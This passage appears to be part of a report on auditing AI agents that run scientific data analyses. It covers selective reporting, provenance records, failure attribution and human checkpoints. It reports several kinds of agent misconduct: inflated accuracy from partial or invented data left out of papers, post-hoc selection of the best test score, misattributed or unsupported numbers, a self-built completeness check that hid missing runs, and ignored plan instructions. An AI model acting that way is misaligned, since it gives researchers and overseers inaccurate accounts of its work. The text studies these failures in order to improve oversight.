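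Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a larger experiment with four older language models, which analysed three datasets in nearly 5,000 runs. One dataset concerned whether soccer referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, a question on which 29 human teams had earlier split 20 to 9. Another concerned whether people who watch more television news hold political views that better match their stated ideology. All agents had to estimate the same quantity, so they could not disagree just by answering different questions. An auditing agent rejected a third of the runs for faults such as invented results. Conclusions still conflicted across the remaining runs, and on the television question even the direction of the estimated effect varied.

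Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, telling some agents that the hypothesis was implausible and explicitly encouraging others to search for an analysis that supported it. The share of runs supporting the hypothesis differed between these groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset. The audit rejected many of the runs that had searched for support, but a difference between the groups remained among the runs that passed. Simply describing the hypothesis as plausible or implausible had a much smaller effect.

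This makes selective reporting a serious risk. Suppose there is no real effect and each run has a 5% chance of finding one. If someone makes n independent runs and reports the most favorable, the chance of a false finding is

1 − 0.95ⁿ

If 20 runs were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 64%. Runs on the same data are not independent, so the true figure would be lower, but still well above 5%. A human team would rarely have time to repeat a whole analysis 20 times, but an agent can do it in days, and a reader who sees only one report cannot tell that it happened. Bertran and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the range of results and the full prompts alongside any analysis by agents.

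Testing only the choices that researchers list in advance can miss important ones. According to *ForkSCOPE* (2026), about a third of the 1,120 choices that Bertran and colleagues recovered did not fit their prepared list, and in one case such a choice changed the conclusion.

Repeating an analysis exposes accidental slips and fragile conclusions, but not an error that every run makes. If all the agents copy the same wrong luminosity from the documentation, 150 runs will produce similar wrong cross sections, and the small spread will make the result look more reliable.

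### When nobody knows the answer

Most of these tests work even when the real answer is unknown, because they use simulated data or compare the analysis's own results with one another. Menzo and colleagues note that particle physics research often lacks an easy, independent way to check correctness, so analysts must combine several partial checks.

Analysts can use the same code to measure something known. Physicists have published a measurement of another jet property from the ALEPH data used for the Lund plane result. If the agents measured that property with the same selection and correction and got the published value, an error in the shared steps would be less likely. Analysts can also divide the data by year or by part of the detector and check that the results agree. This can find a fault that affects only some of the data, but not one that affects all of it equally.

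Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) had agents run measurements at a synchrotron, a source of intense X-rays. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, they conclude that programs can often check whether an operation worked, but that judging a scientific interpretation often requires a person.

In the Lund plane result, for example, multiplying each simulation's prediction by a single factor between 1.10 and 1.17 removes the overall excess in the measured density, but this does not show whether the simulations produce too few splittings or the analysis counts too many.

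## What records are needed to trace an error to its source?

A failed test shows that something is wrong with an analysis, but rarely which step caused it. Finding that step requires both a trace and provenance. A trace is the full record of the agents' messages, code, commands and outputs, and the 64 errors in the J/psi analyses were found in records of this kind. Provenance is the recorded chain from a particular claim back to the data, code and decisions that produced it. A trace can be complete and still lack provenance. For example, a folder with every file the agents wrote does not show which file a number in the paper came from.

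### What a paper hides

Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, measured how much a trace helps. They looked for four faults in machine-learning research by agents:

- choosing benchmarks (standard datasets for comparing methods) that make the results look good
- data leakage, where information from the test data gets into the training
- misuse of metrics, where the agent reports whichever measure of performance looks best
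- post-hoc selection, where the agent runs many experiments and reports the one with the best test score

Luo and colleagues tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, on a task they invented so that the models could not have seen the answers in training. The systems had to classify strings of colored shapes according to a hidden rule.

In one experiment, 20 or 30% of the test examples were deliberately mislabeled, so a valid method should score no higher than about 80 or 70%, respectively. The AI Scientist v2 reported 100% in three of its 20 runs and 97.48% in a fourth. It had used only part of the supplied data or made up a new dataset, and it sometimes left this out of its papers. It had not looked at the test data in advance.

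Another experiment tested how the systems choose which result to report. Luo and colleagues gave each system five finished experiments and then reversed only their test scores, so that the experiment with the worst training and validation results had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 had never chosen that experiment before the change. Afterwards, it did so in 49% of 200 trials, and a reader of the resulting paper would not see the other four experiments.

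Some biases are not visible even in the full record of a single run. When Agent Laboratory had to choose from a randomly ordered list of 20 benchmarks, it took the first four in 82.4% of the runs in which it made a choice. Someone checking only one of those runs would see four reasonable datasets and have no way to notice the pattern.

For each fault, Luo and colleagues then collected 200 research projects, half of which contained it. They asked a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, to identify the faulty ones, first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code:

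| Fault | Accuracy with the paper alone | Accuracy with paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Misuse of metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| All four | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the paper alone, the auditor caught 47.0% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 44.3% of the sound ones. This was barely better than guessing, which would be right half the time. With the logs and code as well, the auditor caught 78.3% of the faulty projects and wrongly flagged 30.0% of the sound ones.

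That false alarm rate is still a problem. If 100 of 1,000 projects contained a fault, the auditor would flag about 78 of them, along with 270 of the 900 sound projects. Only about 22% of its flags would be correct, so a flag is only a reason to look at a project more closely.

The improvement may also be smaller for naturally occurring faults. Leakage and misuse of metrics were rare or absent in the systems' own work, so Luo and colleagues planted them by hand and, for leakage, changed the logs to match. An agent that makes these mistakes itself may not leave such clear evidence. But the auditor was a mid-2025 model, and a current one would probably make better use of the same files.

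PNAS published a version of the study in 2026. Experiments by Queen and colleagues with DiscoveryAgent's research records support the finding but don't replicate it, because they used a different system and different errors. Luo and colleagues recommend that journals and conferences require the logs and code for any research that agents carry out autonomously.

### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

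Such a rule helps only if the agents keep usable records. The instructions for *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of open research problems, required files such as a plan dated before the evaluation runs, a training log for each repetition and a list of attempts. The required files or records were inadequate in 128 of the 135 submissions.

A check for missing work can itself be incomplete. In one project, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings, but its launch script included them at only one. It then built a completeness check from the script's list, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs complete although four planned runs had never started. Comparing the runs with the original plan would have revealed the gap.

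The benchmark's judge, a language model, failed 114 of the 135 submissions on integrity. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) checked 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand and found that invented numbers are probably the smaller part of the problem. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. The rest had no source in the files. The agent may have invented them, or it may have calculated them without saving the results.

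This makes it nearly useless to check a number automatically by searching the files for it. That check accepted 87 to 95% of the numbers that came from the wrong source. For example, one paper reported a result of 0.1000, a value that appeared 24 times in the agent's files, and the closest match was a configuration setting.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues wrote a program that compares the words around a number in the paper with the labels attached to the same value in the result files. It repeats the comparison with up to ten slightly different numbers, called decoys. If a decoy matches equally well, the original match could easily be chance. The program certifies a number only if it matches better than every decoy and the words around it overlap enough with the labels.

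People confirmed 78 of the 85 numbers that the program certified, but the program certified only about a quarter of all the numbers. Most of the rest were also traceable (57% in one sample and 72% in another), so treating every uncertified number as false would be wrong more often than right. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the traceable numbers, but it accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

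The count of 114 makes the verdicts on whole papers look more certain than they are. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different model regrade 30 submissions with the same rubric, it passed twice as many as the official judge had. Much of this investigation would be unnecessary if the software recorded each number's source when the agent put it in the paper.

### Following a decision from idea to result

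An auditor needs to trace more than numbers. Luthra and colleagues also wanted to know who had proposed, approved and corrected each step of their synchrotron experiments. Their system, VISION-CC, has a lead agent and four specialists that operate the instrument, analyse the data, choose the next measurement and report the results. One scientist directed the agents through three sessions on nanoparticle films.

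Luthra and colleagues kept every message between the scientist and the agents and among the agents themselves. The transcripts contain about 4,800 messages, roughly 6.6 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Nobody could read all of that closely, so they built an audit that works in four steps:

1. Language models label each message by its purpose, such as an idea, a decision, a finding or a correction, without seeing who sent it.
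2. Two separate passes extract the individual events, since one message can contain several. If only one pass finds an event, two of three verifiers must confirm it.
3. The audit links related events, for instance a correction to the claim it corrects. Again, two of three verifiers must agree.
4. Where an idea led to a change in the code, the audit joins the idea, the decision, the edit and the result into a chain. Three verifiers check the links with the code changes in front of them.

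One chain shows why a list of settings is not enough. The scientist wanted measurements as close as 0.01 mm apart, and the lead agent confirmed that the system had this setting. But the scientist noticed on a plot that the measured positions still lay on a 0.05 mm grid. The agent that chose the measurements then found the fault in the code and fixed it. A record of the settings would have listed the correct value, 0.01 mm, so the error was visible only in the measured positions.

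The audit found 392 corrections. Depending on the session, 59 to 68% of them involved more than one participant in making, noticing or fixing the error. A single participant did all three in only 7 to 13%. Agents caught mistakes by the scientist, who had given them the wrong data folder, a value ten times off and an inaccurate distance between sample and detector. Such errors can't be traced to their source unless the record includes people's instructions as well as the agents' work.

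An agent's memory cannot replace the record. In the second session, the lead agent could hold less text at once, so the software condensed its history 21 times. The specialists then corrected many of the lead agent's statements about their programs, and Luthra and colleagues suspect the condensing caused these errors.

### How far people agreed with the audit

Two human raters labelled a sample of 60 messages, which deliberately included 17 hard cases. One of them chose the same label as the audit for 53% of the messages and the other for 57%. Some agreement would occur by chance, so Luthra and colleagues report Cohen's κ, which corrects for this:

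κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

For the first rater, chance agreement was about 16%, so κ = (0.53 − 0.16) / (1 − 0.16) ≈ 0.44. For the second rater, κ was 0.48. The two raters agreed with each other at a similar level (κ = 0.47), so the audit agreed with them about as well as another person would have. Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels, such as idea and decision.

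The chains matter more for tracing an error. A human rater confirmed 18 of 21 correction chains but only 8 of 13 decision chains. Two OpenAI models each accepted 12 of the same 13 decision chains and agreed with the person on only 7, so each model accepted all five chains that the person rejected. Thirteen is a small sample, and the person may have been wrong about some of them. The two raters also appear, from their initials, to be authors of the study. Still, agreement between models is no substitute for a person reading the chain.

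Luthra and colleagues caution that individual labels and links are uncertain and that their findings are based on overall shares. That is reasonable for a study of teamwork, but anyone tracing one wrong number to its source needs each link in the chain to be right and has to check it against the original messages.

### Why the responsible step is hard to find

Several groups are trying to automate this search. In automated failure attribution, a program analyzes the transcript of a failed run to try to identify the agent and step responsible.

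It isn't always clear which step is the source of an error. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) defines the source as the earliest step whose error causes the failure. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines it as the earliest step after which every possible continuation fails. Suppose one agent copies the wrong luminosity into an analysis and a reviewing agent later approves it. The source is the copying step under the first definition, but it may be the approval under the second, because the analysis could still have been corrected until then.

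Programs also do much better at naming the agent than the step. A common test set, Who&When, contains 184 failed runs from two multi-agent systems, each labelled with its decisive error, as *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) describes. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) gives these results for a language model that screens the transcripts directly:

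| Part of the test set | Correct agent | Correct step |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-crafted | 53.45% | 18.97% |
| Algorithm-generated | 42.06% | 29.35% |

The paper's proposed method, which models how errors spread from one step to the next, finds the responsible step more often. But every method the paper compares is still much less accurate at finding the responsible step than at finding the responsible agent.

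Naming the agent that made an error is easier than finding the faulty message, partly because one agent often does much of the work. In VISION-CC, the lead agent introduced 190 of the 392 errors. A program that always blamed the lead agent would therefore have been right 48% of the time, but it would not have helped anyone find the faulty message among the thousands that agent sent.

These results come from runs by GPT-4o, a much older model than current systems use, so they may not reflect today's failures well. The test is also easier in one respect than auditing a data analysis, because the program is told that every run failed, whereas a silent error produces no warning.

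Knowing what is wrong makes an error's source easier to find. The VISION-CC audit found the message that introduced the error for 356 of its 392 corrections, but in each case somebody had already explained in the transcript what the mistake was. Similarly, a physicist who knows that every cross section is 11.5 times too small can check only the few factors that multiply all of them.

*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) describes AgentRx, a method that tries to supply such clues. A language model first lists conditions that a correct run should satisfy, and the method then tests every step against them. This could detect a wrong luminosity if the model's list included a condition that specified how to calculate it.

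The best way to confirm a suspicion is to correct the suspected step and rerun everything after it. If the result changes as expected, the step mattered. Rerunning the analysis requires saved versions of the project, which Queen and colleagues used to return to the fifth round after they found the leaked test data. Repeating a physical experiment may be impossible because the X-ray beam or the passage of time can change the sample, so the record may be the only evidence of the sample's earlier state.

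### A provenance record for one number

A useful record has to be much shorter than a transcript. Ang, Lipovich and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI in Bioinformatics*, propose a format called THREAD-Bio. It connects the research question to the data, the agents' actions and decisions, the results, the checks, any contradictory evidence, the human approvals and the final claim. It is not yet an established standard.

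The example below applies the idea to the J/psi cross section of about 2.23 nanobarns per GeV. The physics values come from the analysis by Cui and colleagues. The identifiers, file names, approval and model entry are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Prompt J/psi cross section in one interval, 2.23 nb/GeV |
| Data version | CMS 2010 public release, file list 3, checksum 7c1e09 |
| Code version | Commit 4f2a91c, script cross_section.py |
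| Model version | Name and release date of the agent's model, version 6 of its instructions |
| Fitted value | 437 particles, from fit 18 |
| Luminosity | 3.04 inverse picobarns, summed over the periods when the chosen trigger was fully active |
| Other parameters | Acceptance 0.1075, efficiency 0.333, interval 1 GeV × 1.8 units of rapidity |
| Decision | Use one trigger, because the agent can simulate it; do not use the release total of 35.0 |
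| Checks | Fit converged; plot inspected; 0.88 times the published value of 2.54 |
| Not evaluated | Effect of several simultaneous collisions |
| Earlier values | 2.31, before a correction to the efficiency in commit 9b03d7e |
| Approver | J. Smith, 12 October 2026, after opening the fit plot and the luminosity table |

A checksum is a short code calculated from a file's contents, so it shows whether the file has changed. A commit identifies one saved version of the code.

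The luminosity entry is useful because it includes a source, without which an auditor could not tell what the number covers. If the entry read "35.0, from the release documentation", an auditor would see at once that the number is for the whole release, while the analysis described in the decision entry uses one trigger.

The list of earlier values preserves alternatives that the agents tried. Ang and colleagues warn that keeping only the final successful run can hide these alternatives. They distinguish a repair that corrects a file path from one that can alter the scientific result by changing a threshold or a statistical comparison. In the Higgs analysis, the list would have contained the first signal strength, 0.34, which the agents' short paper left out.

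Software should fill in most of the fields automatically and store them where the agents cannot edit them. Luo and colleagues altered the code and the logs together when they planted leaks, and an agent with access to both could do the same. The reasons for decisions are harder to capture, but someone has to write them down at the time. Luthra and colleagues cite a study of microscope records by Kalinin and colleagues, who could not fully recover the reasons afterwards.

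Even with a complete record, it may be impossible to repeat the work. Luo and colleagues had to replace one of the models in The AI Scientist v2 because its provider had retired it. Outsiders may also be unable to see the whole record. Luthra and colleagues published an edited excerpt from one session's audit and offer the rest on request, subject to the facility's security rules.

### Whether the stated reason was the real one

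The record above states that the agent used one trigger because it was able to simulate that trigger. That is a good reason, but the agent may have tried several triggers and preferred the one whose result was closest to the published value. Saving more of the agent's stated reasoning would not show whether this happened, because Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite research showing that a model's stated reasoning need not reflect how it reached its answer. The VISION-CC audit has the same limit because it relies on the messages to determine who corrected what, and THREAD-Bio does not require a model's private reasoning.

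Researchers can test a stated reason by repeating the decision under different conditions. They could restore the project to the moment before the choice, hide the published value and run the agent many times. If the agent chose other triggers more often, the recorded reason would be incomplete at best. In the Higgs analysis, researchers could tell the agents that the first fit gave 1.20 instead of 0.34. If the agents still replaced the guessed background uncertainty just as often, the explanation that they were correcting a poor estimate would be much more credible.

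## At which points does expert intervention reduce errors?

Expert intervention probably reduces errors most at decisions that later work depends on and that no test inside the analysis can check, such as how to define a quantity, what the data cover and what the result means. The evidence is indirect, because most studies describe errors that an expert found or prevented, and hardly any repeat the same analysis with and without the expert. It is therefore unclear how many errors a given checkpoint removes.

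### Four designs from particle physics

Four particle-physics projects involved experts at different points in the analysis. In *Agentic AI*, Badea, Maggi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Code and Codex measure thrust in archived ALEPH data. Thrust describes how closely the particles from a collision line up along a single axis. The physicists reviewed every attempt and wrote no analysis code by hand. Cui and colleagues divided their J/psi measurements into five stages, with a mandatory checkpoint after each.

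In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (Gao, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), agents simulated collisions at the CEPC, a proposed electron-positron collider. They could explore on their own but needed a person's permission to start a large simulation or alter a fixed definition. In JFC, Moreno and colleagues planned only one human checkpoint, just before unblinding.

| Design | What the expert sees | What the expert can change | What is costly to change later |
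|---|---|---|---|
| Review of every attempt (thrust) | Plots, event counts and text after each attempt | Anything, through the next prompt | Early choices such as the event selection, which every later step uses |
| Five checkpoints (J/psi) | Set numbers and plots at the end of each stage | The current stage, before the next begins | The trigger and selection, once the efficiencies depend on them |
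| Permission for major actions (CEPC) | Proposed actions, tests and their results | Fixed definitions, large simulations and the interpretation | Simulation settings, once 200,000 events exist |
| One gate (JFC) | A summary, a checklist, the result on a tenth of the data and links to all files | Approve, request changes or halt | The method, once everyone has seen the full result |

### What the physicists caught

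Experts who review an analysis frequently can notice problems that nobody thought to test for. Badea and colleagues plotted the direction of the thrust axis and found too many events at certain angles around the beam. They traced the excess to one region of the detector and checked it before continuing. The total number of selected events, about 1.33 million, would hardly have shown such a local fault. They do not report how much the fault would have changed the measurement.

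The physicists also included acceptance criteria in their prompts. For example, when the agent applied the detector's effects to its corrected result, the outcome had to match the measured data within statistical precision. The physicists had to approve five kinds of choice before treating any result as final: the selection of particles and events, the strength of the correction for detector effects, the way to combine uncertainties, the final figures and the interpretation.

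Cui and colleagues specified more exactly what the physicist should look at and when:

1. The agent reads the reference paper and summarizes the definitions it will use, such as the limits of each interval and the point from which to measure a particle's path. It has not yet written any analysis code.
2. The agent selects the events, and the physicist compares the number left after each rule with the published analysis.
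3. The agent fits the data. Every fit must meet numerical conditions, and the physicist also looks at the plotted curves.
4. The agent simulates the detector, and the physicist reviews the settings, the correction factors and the resulting acceptance and efficiency.
5. The agent proposes sources of systematic uncertainty, and the physicist decides which procedures are appropriate.

Changes require more rework at each later checkpoint in this list. At the first, correcting a wrong definition means editing a sentence. By the fourth, the agent has run 238,180 simulated decays through a model of the detector and calculated efficiencies with the same trigger and selection as in the data. A physicist who rejects the trigger at that point must also discard the efficiencies.

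At the second checkpoint, for example, the table of event counts for the proton data starts with 52 million collisions and narrows to 499,058 muon pairs, 23,338 candidates and finally 21,804 events from the chosen trigger. An expert who knows the published analysis could see within a minute or two if a rule removed far too many events or far too few.

Before the agent could simulate anything, Gao and colleagues required it to read the published study, trace each choice to a place in the text and list whatever the text left open instead of guessing. People then authorized the work step by step. They finalized the selections, the definition of the measured quantity and the statistical procedure before evaluating the main simulation, and compared the results with the published ones only after that.

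All four values came within about 2% of the published numbers. These matches are weaker evidence than four independent ones would be, because each selection is a subset of the one before. The team had told the agent not to use the published values but had not blocked access to them.

Fixing the definitions mattered more when the agent looked for an effect with no published answer. In an early test on 1,000 events, requiring that a muon have little activity around it appeared to shift the measured quantity by about 0.66. With the final definition, the same events gave 0.24 ± 0.27 and the full 200,000 gave 0.043 ± 0.019, so the first estimate was about 15 times too large. Gao and colleagues kept it out of the conclusions, but they share the credit with the agent, which proposed many of the tests. The agent also rejected a misleading measure of how close each muon was to a jet. It had found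 that the nearest "jet" was at zero distance for 37.5% of muons, because the list of jets included the muons themselves.

### What JFC's gate can and cannot stop

The person at JFC's gate gets a checklist with seven criteria:

- the background model passes its closure tests
- the agents have evaluated the systematic uncertainties, and the fit is stable
- the expected results make physical sense
- the fit recovers injected signals
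- a tenth of the data shows no unexpected problems
- the agents' review has ended in a pass
- the draft note is ready for publication apart from the full result

Most of these criteria record whether the agents' own tests and reviews succeeded. None requires checking whether an uncertainty was measured or guessed. In the Higgs analysis, the 35% uncertainty on the top-quark background was a guess. A person could have found this by opening the statistical model, but the checklist would not have led them to it.

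After any requested changes, the agents review the work again and the gate reopens. If the person halts the run, the reason goes into the log, and work can resume only after someone has dealt with it. The arbiter can send a problem to a person earlier, but only if the agents detect it.

The gate protects well against steering because it comes at the last moment when a person can criticize the method without knowing the answer. But that is late for finding a bad event selection, because the agents have by then built the statistical model and drafted a full note based on that selection. The imperfect correction that distorted the Z width entered at the selection stage, and the gate did not stop it.

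Nobody can become blind again after seeing the full data, which is a more serious obstacle to going back than computing time, since a complete JFC run takes about ten hours. Once the person approves, only one reviewing agent and the programmed checks examine the full result before the agents write the final documentation, which the whole panel reviews. A second human check of the full result before that stage would be useful, particularly if the agents want to change the fit.

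### How much of HLER's gain comes from people?

In *HLER* (Human-in-the-Loop Economic Research; Zhu and Wang, 2026), a person chooses the research question from a list at the start and decides at the end whether the finished paper is good enough to release. Seven kinds of agent do the rest of the work, including checking the dataset, proposing questions, planning the statistics, and writing and reviewing the paper.

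Zhu and Wang ran HLER 14 times on three datasets, including a Chinese health survey with 57,203 observations. They also had the same language model propose questions from only the name of the dataset and a broad description of the field. Two researchers judged whether the data contained the variables each question needed, whether the design suited the data and whether HLER's methods could answer the question. Of HLER's 79 questions, 69 (87%) passed. Of the 82 questions proposed from only the name and description, 34 (41%) passed, and their most common fault was a variable that did not exist.

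This gain came from showing the agent what was in the dataset, not from the human gate, since the researchers scored every proposal, including those nobody chose. Human selection could make up for much of the difference. If 41% of questions are feasible and someone can choose from six independent ones, the chance that none is feasible is 0.59⁶, or about 4%. An economist who knows the data would therefore nearly always find a usable question on either list. Checking the dataset first saves the economist from reading many infeasible ones.

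A feasible question can still get a wrong answer. HLER completed 12 of its 14 runs without further help, but completion is also weak evidence of correctness. Neither gate requires a person to approve the statistical method before seeing the estimates. The person deciding whether to release the paper already knows whether the finding is interesting, which could make them more lenient about how the agents reached it.

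A later, larger HLER experiment, with 280 runs on four datasets, reportedly found critical failures in 72% of runs by an unconstrained system and 16% of runs by HLER. This difference does not isolate the effect of human oversight, because HLER also kept language models from executing the data work. Even in the earlier version, a language model planned the regressions and standard statistical software calculated them. This division of work prevents some invented or miscalculated numbers even without human oversight.

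Separating the effects requires a factorial design, which tests every combination of the safeguards:

| | Language model executes the data work | Fixed software executes the data work |
|---|---|---|
| No human gates | Neither safeguard | Effect of the software alone |
| Human gates | Effect of the gates alone | Both safeguards |

If fixed software without gates already brought failures close to 16%, people would have contributed little to the reduction. The reduction also depends on how a critical failure is defined, because a person who rejects a bad paper at the final gate reduces the number of bad papers released but not the number of failed runs.

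### A clinical analysis repeated 27 times

The most informative study of expert input comes from ophthalmology. In *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), Wu, Fu and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 data from a published study of 7,802 eyes treated for a disease that damages central vision. The original authors had released their data and code, so Wu and colleagues could compare the agent's work with a known analysis at five stages: proposing questions, planning the statistics, preparing the data, running the analysis and writing up the findings.

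They used Claude in three modes. In Chat, it could write code but not run it on its own; in Code, it could do both; and in Cowork, it had the most freedom, including the choice of programming language. In each mode, the agent worked with three levels of guidance: the data alone, from which it had to propose questions; a clinical aim, from which it wrote and executed its own plan; or a detailed plan written by the investigators. They ran each combination three times, for 27 runs in total, 18 of which analysed data.

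All nine of the agent's own plans named suitable statistical methods. The problems appeared mostly when the agent turned a plan into code:

| | Chat | Code | Cowork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent's own plan | 184 eyes missing in all three runs; one script crashed | 184 eyes missing in all three runs | 184 eyes missing in one run; another used a variable that its own plan excluded |
| Investigators' plan | Main effect too small in two runs | Main effect too small in one run | Main effect too small in one run; another failed completely |

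For one outcome, the agent counted 5,794 eyes instead of the 5,978 in the original analysis because it used a strict inequality at a boundary of the selection. The same mistake occurred in all three repetitions in Chat and all three in Code, so repeating the analysis in either mode would not have exposed it. In a separate test, the model could recall the published figure of 5,978, but it did not use this to correct its count.

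The investigators' plan specified the boundary and fixed most of these errors. Wu and colleagues write that every completed run with this plan had the right number of eyes, but their run-by-run results show an incorrect count of 5,809 eyes in one of the eight runs.

The same plan also told the agent to leave the number of injections out of the model and explained why, but all eight completed runs included it. This matters for the hazard ratio, which here measures how much faster eyes reached good vision if they started with better vision. The original value was 1.434, meaning that the rate was about 43% higher for each five additional letters a patient could read at the start. In four runs, the agent got between 1.219 and 1.264, an apparent advantage of only 22 to 26%. In the other four, the value was almost exactly right, so someone who checked only the result would have missed the forbidden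 variable.

On this measure, the investigators' detailed plan did not help. Five of the runs in which the agent wrote its own plan reported a hazard ratio of 1.075 for a single letter, which is equivalent to about 1.44 for five letters (1.075⁵). After this conversion, seven of nine runs with the agent's own plan came within 1% of the original hazard ratio, compared with four of nine with the investigators' plan. A difference this large would occur about a third of the time by chance (Fisher's exact test), so it does not show that the investigators' plan did harm. But it is a good reason to check the finished code against the plan instead of assuming that a careful plan is enough, and Wu and colleagues recommend the same check.

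The freest mode had the widest range of outcomes. One Cowork run split the patients' follow-up into 83,088 intervals, compared with 35,949 in the original. This raised the model's concordance, a measure of how often it ranks two eyes correctly, from 0.749 to 0.867, so the faulty analysis looked better than the sound one. The run also reported that patients who started with better vision kept good vision for a shorter time, and its output described this as a paradox. Another Cowork run reported that one drug was superior for an outcome on which the original study had found no difference.

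The study by Wu and colleagues was a pilot with one model and one dataset that people had already cleaned. Runs within a mode often shared the same error, so the 27 runs provide less information than 27 independent runs would. No expert intervened during the runs, so the results show where an expert would have found errors, but not how many a busy reviewer would have caught.

### Which decisions gain most from an expert

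A rough way to compare checkpoints is

expected benefit = P(error) × P(expert notices it) × cost of the error if it remains − cost of the check

Suppose there is a 10% chance that an agent has misunderstood a convention, an expert would notice this 80% of the time, and the mistake would otherwise waste 40 hours of work. With these invented numbers, a check that may take half an hour would save an expected 3.2 hours. Agents make the work easier to redo, so there is less reason to check for errors that a later test would find anyway. There is still a strong reason to check for errors that no later test would find and to check steps that nobody can undo.

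Conventions are a good point for expert review because an expert can read a page of definitions quickly, and a wrong definition can affect every number without causing a failure. Agents can help by listing what they are unsure about, so the expert doesn't have to guess which choices were guesses. In the study by Gao and colleagues, the agent found that the standard treatment of muon mass in a simulation program could change the mass of a muon pair by up to 0.45 GeV. The team then chose one convention for the reference calculation.

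Expert review of the data's scope comes next, because the relevant facts are often outside the data. In the J/psi study, for example, the data lacked head-on lead collisions. The agent did the searching, but a physicist had to know that archived data may have such restrictions and ask about them.

HLER's automatic audit does much of the checking of whether the data can answer a question, so an expert adds less there. Judging whether a question is worth answering is harder to automate. Two graders in the study by Wu and colleagues rated the agent's 18 questions at 4.2 out of 5 for importance but only 3.0 for novelty. Six of the 18 concerned the same prominent variable, whether patients had completed their initial course of injections. The more original questions, such as those on ethnic disparities, scored 2 for feasibility because the dataset lacked the necessary information. An experienced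 clinician could find the missing data or reject these questions before the agent worked on them.

The expert's main contribution at unblinding is deciding whether the method is final, which requires checking the assumptions that could change the result as well as whether the tests passed. The expert should also say in advance which later changes would be acceptable. For example, correcting a coding error would be acceptable, but choosing a different background model would not.

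Interpretation is worth checking even if the calculation appears sound, because it can reveal errors earlier in the analysis. An eye specialist would immediately doubt that better initial vision shortens how long patients see well. Tracing that result back through the code would lead to the 83,088 intervals. This check only catches errors that produce surprising results, so it would have missed the four runs that included the forbidden variable but got the expected hazard ratio.

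Some useful interventions don't require an expert to be present. The agent initially did not test in any of the 18 clinical runs whether the effects stayed constant over time, which the statistical model assumes. When Wu and colleagues later told it to run diagnostic checks, it succeeded in 17 of 18 runs. An expert can write such an instruction once and reuse it, as long as a program or person confirms that the agent followed it.

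### The case against frequent intervention

Frequent intervention takes time, but the physics studies give little indication of how much. Gao and colleagues did not record how long people worked, so they make no claim about speed. Cui and colleagues report that the agent substantially accelerated their analysis, but they leave a measured comparison with conventional work for later. If a physicist has to inspect every fit, much of the time saved may be lost.

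An expert who sees every intermediate result can also steer the analysis towards an expected answer. Badea and colleagues gave their agents the published ALEPH measurement at the start and compared the final result with it in 42 intervals. Cui and colleagues compared fitted values with published ones at the third checkpoint. These comparisons can find real errors, but the physicist may be tempted to stop looking for others once the numbers agree. Bertran and colleagues found that agents are sensitive to instructions, which suggests that they may do little to resist such steering.

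Experts also make mistakes. A scientist at the synchrotron, for example, gave the agents the wrong data folder. The clinical benchmark also had weaknesses. Its original code did not account for two eyes belonging to the same patient, and several important variables violated the assumption of constant effects. The agents reproduced these weaknesses in their initial runs, which counted as agreement with the benchmark. An expert who knows only the standard way to analyse a dataset may approve the same flaws.

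A sensible compromise is for experts to intervene freely while the result is hidden and sparingly once it is visible. One physicist could settle the conventions and the scope of the data with the agents, and a colleague who had not worked on the analysis could decide on unblinding. The colleague would need time to learn the analysis, but would be less likely to defend choices the first physicist had helped make.

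## Can expert review keep pace with what agents produce?

Expert review cannot keep pace if experts have to read everything that agents can produce. It can keep pace if a laboratory runs only as many analyses as its experts have time to check, or if the experts check a well-chosen part of the output. Checking a part works only if people recognise the errors they see, and in the few experiments that measured this, they often did not.

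### Production and reading time

A JFC run takes about ten hours, and the final note should have 50 to 100 pages. If one run follows another without a break, a single copy of the system can finish about 17 analyses in a week. The time an expert needs to read the notes is

reading hours = analyses × pages per note × minutes per page / 60

The reading speeds below are assumptions, not measurements. For ten analyses a week, the formula gives these weekly totals:

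| Assumed speed | 50-page notes | 75-page notes | 100-page notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 minutes a page | 25 hours | 37.5 hours | 50 hours |
| 5 minutes a page | 42 hours | 62.5 hours | 83 hours |
| 10 minutes a page | 83 hours | 125 hours | 167 hours |

At five minutes a page, a 75-page note takes a little over six hours to review. A physicist working 40 hours a week only on review would finish about six notes a week, while one copy of JFC could write 17, and the laboratory can add copies much more easily than physicists.

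Physicists have always had to read one another's notes, but a few days of reading added little to a collider analysis, which typically takes years according to Moreno and colleagues. With JFC, reading the note takes more than half as long as producing it. Moreno and colleagues also want agents' results to undergo the same scrutiny as any other collaboration paper, which normally means at least three levels of review. If three people read each note, the 62.5 hours in the middle of the table become 187.5.

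These hours cover only reading. To find where a number came from, an expert has to open the code or the trace, and traces are long even for small tasks. *The Oversight Fallacy*, a July 2026 report by Passi and Singh from the research institute Data & Society, describes five agents that had to find which two birthplaces of US presidents are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words, about the length of a research paper.

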